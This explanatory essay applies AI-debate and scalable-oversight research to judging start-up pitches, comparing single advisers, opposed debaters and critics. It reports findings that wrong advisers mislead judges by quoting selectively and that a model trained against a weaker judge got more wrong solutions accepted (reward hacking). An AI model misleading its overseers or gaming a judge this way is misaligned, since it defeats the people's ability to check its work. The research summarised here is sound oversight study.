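Opposing material can counter selective reporting because an opponent has a reason to report the bad news that a founder leaves out. If a founder doesn't mention that ten clinics have cancelled, removing the adjectives from the founder's account won't reveal it, but a rival scheduling company would readily report it.

Hearing the other side also demands less of the judge. When only the founder speaks, the judge has to notice what is missing and guess why, which many people fail to do. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can make this reasoning unnecessary. If two parties with opposed interests both know the facts and can prove what they say, each will supply the facts that help its side. Even a judge who takes everything at face value can then reach the right decision. Few pitches meet these conditions, because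 the founder's opponents have rarely seen the accounts.

Most of the evidence comes from research on AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. AI safety researchers study it as a way to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. They often compare it with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. An adviser arguing for a wrong answer is the closest controlled equivalent of a founder pitching a bad company.

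### One adviser or two

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested judges on hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Only the advisers could read the story. They could quote from it, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and the same limit on total words. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

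| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts made the model judge less accurate when it heard from a lone adviser, but more accurate when it heard a debate.

People's mistakes show why a second adviser helped. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts and found that in 74% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was wrong. These advisers quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. When no contrary passage appeared, the judge couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding one or none existed. An investor reading a pitch that omits recent revenue faces the same problem. In debates, the most common cause of error was a poor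 choice of quotes by the adviser with the right answer.

Model judges did even better when the advisers could only quote, and worse when they could only argue. Much of the benefit therefore came from checkable evidence, and the advisers' own arguments partly offset it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Consultancy is a weak baseline because the lone adviser is wrong half the time, so they also had the judges answer without an adviser. When the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge did clearly better with debate than alone. When everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate between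 copies of itself than when it answered alone.

Every judge did best when it read the article itself. An investor who can get the company's accounts should therefore give them to the judge instead of having two models argue about them.

### When the lone adviser is wrong

The average accuracy for consultancy hides a large difference between cases where the adviser is right and cases where it is wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with help from one GPT-4o adviser (consultancy) or two (debate), who cited sources. Their published breakdown of 448 consultancies and 448 debates gives these accuracies.

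| Advice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, who was right | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, who was wrong | 61% | 37% |
| Two opposed advisers | 63% | 70% |

A wrong adviser lowered accuracy by 24 points. People who heard both sides were 33 points more accurate than people who heard only the wrong adviser, but 14 points less accurate than people who heard only the right one. At these rates, hearing one adviser would lead to better accuracy than hearing both if that adviser were right more than about 70% of the time.

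Kenton and Siegel's group found the same trade-off with model judges in cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Debate made the judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Since these advisers chose correctly on 71–88% of questions, debate had little overall advantage, and on some tasks it did worse.

Founders argue that their company will succeed whether or not it is any good, unlike an adviser who picks a side after studying the question. When most companies fail, the founder is usually wrong, and a second adviser helps most when the first is wrong.

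Debate also improved people's confidence ratings. Their average Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

### Newer judges gain less

The models in these studies are old, and newer judges can often answer correctly without a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Neither side had a document that the judge couldn't see.

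People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but barely changed with a single adviser (51% before and 49% after). The group that read debates started ten points lower, so some of its gain may be a drift back towards 50%. The table shows the results for six of the model judges.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
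| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. A judge that is already right 85–93% of the time has little to learn from the debater with the right answer, but the other debater can still mislead it. An investor's model knows less at the start, since it can't already know how many clinics have cancelled. These results are therefore a reason to avoid holding debates about facts the judge already knows, but they are weaker evidence about debates where an opponent brings new facts.

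For some judges, the debate also reinforced a false belief they started with. Carro and colleagues put a false general belief into the judges' instructions, and the judges then got most of the questions wrong. After the judges read both sides, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. The models may have been role-playing. If the effect is real, though, a judge that has already absorbed a founder's optimism may not lose it by reading a rebuttal. It would be safer to show the judge both texts before it forms a view, and to reverse their order in half the runs.

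### Arguing for and against a start-up

Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026), in *DIALECTIC*, applied this idea to investment. Their system uses GPT-5 mini in several roles:

1. It breaks four broad questions, about the company, team, product and market, into smaller ones. It answers them from company descriptions, the company's website and web searches.
2. It writes arguments for and against investing that cite these answers. A critic attacks each argument, and an evaluator scores how convincing it is on 14 criteria.
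3. It rewrites the arguments, scores them again and keeps the best. After two rounds, four remain on each side.
4. It subtracts the total score of the arguments against from the total for, then adds a threshold that the investor can set.

They tested it on 259 European start-ups that five investment funds had been watching in 2021, using information from before each company's first funding round. A start-up counted as successful if it had raised a Series A or later round by September 2025, and 25% had. They used half the companies to choose the settings and the other half for the final test.

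In the final test, the system ranked start-ups about as well as chance. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of ranking, was 0.24, and a random order would score about 0.25 when a quarter of the companies succeed. It did better on the companies used to choose the settings, as expected, because the settings were picked to suit them.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the system matches the precision of human investors, but the funds had invested in only six of the 259 companies, two of which succeeded, so the human benchmark could easily have been much higher or lower. They also didn't report results for the same system without the arguments against investing, so the study can't show whether those arguments helped.

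The scoring method may be part of the problem. Every company gets four arguments on each side, however lopsided the evidence is, and the score depends on how convincing they sound rather than how much they change the probability of success. Both sides also draw on the same collected facts, many of which came from the company. If the web search doesn't find the cancellations, neither set of arguments can include them.

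### A critic, a rebuttal or a question

A full debate may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which one model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its answer, while a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which weights right and wrong answers equally, by 14 to 16 points. Judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers, and they rejected right ones about as often as before.

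In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work far less once it had the critic's opinion to rely on. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it suggests testing, before using a critic, whether the critic outperforms the judge on cases with known answers and whether the judge still checks the critic's claims.

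Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. This is encouraging for the simplest remedy, which is to place one written rebuttal beside the pitch. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar arrangement from earlier work, in which the judge reads separate arguments for each answer and the advisers never respond to each other. This was the strongest alternative to debate tested there. No one appears to have published a test of rebuttals placed beside real pitches.

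The simplest version is to ask the judge itself for reasons why the project might fail. There is good evidence that this helps people. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) found that people who wrote down a reason against their chosen answer became less overconfident, while those who wrote a reason for it did not. The closest evidence for models comes from the study by Bhalla and Gligorić, in which reasoning about the opposite remark made Claude Opus 4.6 much less sycophantic. That shows models can resist a slant this way, but not that their forecasts improve.

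Asking a model why a company might fail also signals that it should lower its estimate. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a more balanced prompt called a *pre-mortem*, which asks the model to imagine that its forecast turned out badly wrong and explain why. The model does this once supposing the forecast was too high and once supposing it was too low. If the model were judging a pitch, considering why its forecast might be too low would protect a good company from being marked down by a judge told to look only for problems.

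### One rebuttal that corrects and one that overshoots

Suppose 20% of comparable companies become profitable, or odds of 1 to 4. The dental founder reports 40 sign-ups and says revenue tripled in a year. If companies that become profitable are four times as likely as the others to have such figures, the odds rise to 1 to 1, and a judge that infers nothing from the missing information answers 50%.

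A former employee then writes a rebuttal, with documents, showing that 10 clinics have cancelled and that revenue has been flat for five months. If these facts are a quarter as likely for companies that become profitable as for companies that don't, the odds return to 1 to 4. The judge now estimates 20%, which is right given the full record, without having to consider what the founder left out.

Now suppose that a second company has the same sign-ups and growth, and that its complete accounts also justify 50%. This time the rebuttal comes from a model that has read only the pitch, with instructions to argue against investing. It makes four points:

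- Most start-ups fail.
- Dentists are slow to change software.
- A larger competitor could copy the product.
- The company has a small sales team.

All four points may be true, but the judge should stay at about 50%. The starting odds already include the failure rate, and the other points apply to nearly every young dental software company, including those that succeed. If the judge instead halves the odds for each point, they fall to 1 to 16 and the estimate falls to 6%. This estimate is well below the base rate, and its pessimism is as unjustified as the founder's optimism.

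The investor can detect this by running the critic on past companies, good and bad. A useful critic lowers the estimates for the bad companies much more than for the good ones, as the second reading in Tang and Carson's system did. If it lowers all the estimates equally, the investor could get the same result without a critic.

### When the better arguer is wrong

A debate rewards persuasion, so the more skilful side could win even when it is wrong. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and that this advantage grew with their skill. Kenton and Siegel's group also found this advantage, but no clear sign that it grew with skill on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

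Discussion among judges can also favour the wrong side. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, judges in a minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers only 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8%. An investor who uses several judges should therefore choose different models.

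Critics can also win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematics solutions that a weaker judge would accept. Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions as training went on. When the same model also learned to criticise the solutions, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic.

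But in early trials with no limit on length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time. Most of the solutions were probably right, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct ones. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. A founder's polished pitch and a hurried rebuttal could be just as unequal, so one model should rewrite both to the same length, keeping only claims that the judge can check.

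Even two equally good arguments can mislead a judge by making both outcomes seem equally likely. In the debate experiments, one of two answers was always right and each was equally likely, so 50% was a sensible starting estimate, but for a start-up with a 20% base rate, the starting estimate should be 20%. Models seem prone to this mistake, since Lu and Zhang found that even articles giving equal weight to both sides raised small models' estimates of unlikely events. The investor should therefore ask the judge for a probability instead of a winner, and give it the success rate of similar companies along with the two texts.

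The hardest problem is that an opponent can't supply facts it doesn't have. Both of Khan's debaters had read the story, but a critic that has read only the pitch knows no more about cancellations than the judge. At best, it can point out that the founder gives no recent revenue figures. Outsiders with their own information may also be slanted. Adding one more partisan source may change little, as it did when Khandoga and colleagues added Ukrainian sources to English-language news about the war.

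A critic without access can still be useful if the investor turns its objections into questions for the founder. "Customers may be leaving" is weak evidence against the company, but the founder can answer "How many of the 40 clinics still pay?" and prove the answer. Refusing to answer is much stronger evidence than the original omission, because the founder can no longer say that a two-page pitch had no room for it.
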